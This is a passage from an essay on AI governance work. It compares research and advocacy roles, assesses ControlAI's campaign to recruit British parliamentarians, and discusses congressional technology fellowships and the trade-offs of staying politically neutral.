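Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different jobs. *Techies Wanted* includes a lot of research in its list of jobs, such as forecasting at Epoch and designing tests for AI models. It says congressional staff need at least adequate social and political skills. It also says that people who are good at "bureaucratic politics" are likely to do better in government agencies, and that those who shape policy inside AI companies should be able to navigate a complex organization. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that political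 skills may matter less on a team of technical people.

The job adverts from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch support both guides, but for different jobs. In a small set of interviews with people hiring for AI governance, every organization wanted staff who could develop concrete proposals. Doing so requires both judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out exactly who would have to do what, which is an unusual combination of skills. Think tanks and AI companies also wanted people to build consensus and manage relationships. This evidence doesn't show that the two kinds of skill deserve equal weight, and their relative importance would be hard to measure.

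### Too many researchers?

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complains instead that the field has too many researchers and too few people pushing for laws. García Martínez and the head of CeSIA both cite his estimate that American AI governance has three to four researchers for every advocate. They also point to competition from industry lobbyists. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists, according to figures García Martínez quotes from Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*.

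Green-Lowe ranks work by how far it is from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly. Lobbying for a law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and predicting a trend with no policy attached is four. Work at each step is wasted unless someone does the steps after it. Supporting work is also worth more when it supports more people.

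This is a serious challenge to trends research, but it applies more to a long paper on a narrow question than to a public database. Thousands of people can use the same compute figures, including officials, companies and the advocates themselves. Green-Lowe left Epoch's staff out of the count because governance research didn't seem to be their main purpose. García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more resources, but also relies on research in briefings and puts little emphasis on the ratio.

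Results in Parliament provide a partial test. An assessment that lgonza co-wrote reports that 125 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement by May 5, 2026, with about three staff briefing politicians. Almost half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters went on to sign. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored an amendment that would let the government shut down data centers or AI models in an emergency. The House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment when the assessment came out. The assessment's two writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

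By one estimate, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, slightly faster than a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, which recruited 87. But that estimate starts in December 2024, and García Martínez writes that ControlAI began asking for support in September 2024. Over the full 20 months, the rate is 75 a year, which is still impressive for three people working on an unfamiliar subject.

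Signature counts are also a poor guide to whether a campaign will win a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law gathered 412 MPs' signatures in three and a half years with 10 to 20 parliamentary staff, or 6 to 12 signatures per staff member a year, compared with 25 to 31 for ControlAI. But the climate campaign contributed to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI hasn't yet won a law. The climate campaign also had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of over 100 organizations, and it asked less of MPs, who only had to sign a parliamentary motion.

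The evidence from Washington is thinner. The head of CeSIA reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from "a handful" in early 2023, and that the number has doubled every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling at that rate would have multiplied the number by more than 150 in the roughly 40 months to mid-2026. If "a handful" means five, the number grew only eightfold, which implies a doubling time of just over a year. By the same account, about three members push for safety even when it does them some political harm.

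Advocacy has clearly made more politicians aware of these risks. It's much less clear that moving a trends researcher into advocacy would lead to more legislation than keeping them in research, because nobody has compared the two. Hochman got results in his permit work by doing research that someone in government could use immediately, so researchers don't always have to choose between research and influence.

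### What taking sides costs

Officials value researchers who seem non-partisan, and advocacy can damage that reputation. The head of CeSIA accepts this objection to advocacy and feels it personally. CeSIA gets invited to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people see it as a serious institution, while groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" in international bodies. The proposed answer is for some organizations to press from outside while others advise from within. This can work for a field, but a single researcher can't easily do both.

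Staying neutral also has a drawback. Posner and Conlan argue in *The Politics of Expertise* that as politics becomes more polarized, groups value evidence more for its use in defending positions they already hold. Experts who gained influence by staying neutral increasingly have to compete with analysts who argue for a side.

Researchers can't fully control how neutral they appear. A reader commenting on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* claims that AI safety specialists gave technocratic advice to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that the administration's adoption of the advice was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. This is one person's interpretation, and the opposition has several possible causes. But it seems plausible that people come to see a number as partisan once a president bases a policy on it, however carefully the researcher avoided taking sides.

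### Learning political skills or borrowing them

A fellowship is the most direct way for a researcher to learn how an institution works. Machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff (2026) interviewed for one on August 15, 2023, and flew to Washington 15 days later. Wagstaff was one of six fellows in a rapid-response AI group that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had set up, and worked in Senator Mark Kelly's office, analyzing bills on AI as well as NASA, commercial space and aviation.

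Other fellows describe a pace few researchers are used to. In APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026), physicist Ryan Nesselrodt recalls having 10 or 11 meetings on a busy day. A student who worked for Senator John Hickenlooper had three minutes for a briefing, according to Stanford FSI's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*. The student had to turn long technical papers into things the senator's team could act on, such as legal powers, standards, budgets and deadlines.

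Such people are in demand. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs a fellowship for conservatives, says that technical talent is scarce in Congress, especially on the right. TechCongress (2026), a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, started a class of 16 fellows that January with three weeks of training on bills, memos and committees. At one fellow per office, that covers about 3% of members' offices.

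TechCongress has placed 140 people since it began, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), but a count of placements doesn't show whether laws improved or fellows became better advisers. A reasonable start would be to compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get one, which nobody seems to have done. Fellows do at least get practice. García Martínez compares briefing politicians to tennis because people can't learn either from books, and Akash prepared by role-playing meetings with policymakers and asking for blunt feedback.

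A researcher who lacks political skills can also work with someone who has them. ControlAI usually sends two people to a meeting, and some of its best briefers have research backgrounds. In a similar partnership, MP Alex Sobel drafted the emergency amendment with ControlAI's input. Pairing up is faster than waiting for one person to become an entrepreneur in Meltsner's sense, and it can put legal text in front of legislators. However, these examples come from people who were involved, and people rarely write up failed partnerships. The researcher and the partner should agree at the start not to change the estimate or its range, even if a different number would help the campaign.

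The remaining option is to stay a neutral supplier of data, as Epoch does. This requires the least political skill and best protects the researcher's reputation, but it lets others decide which figures reach an official and when. Neutrality is most useful when the two sides don't trust each other. In the dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks, for example, a senator who suspects both of self-interest could still use a projection from someone with no stake in the answer.
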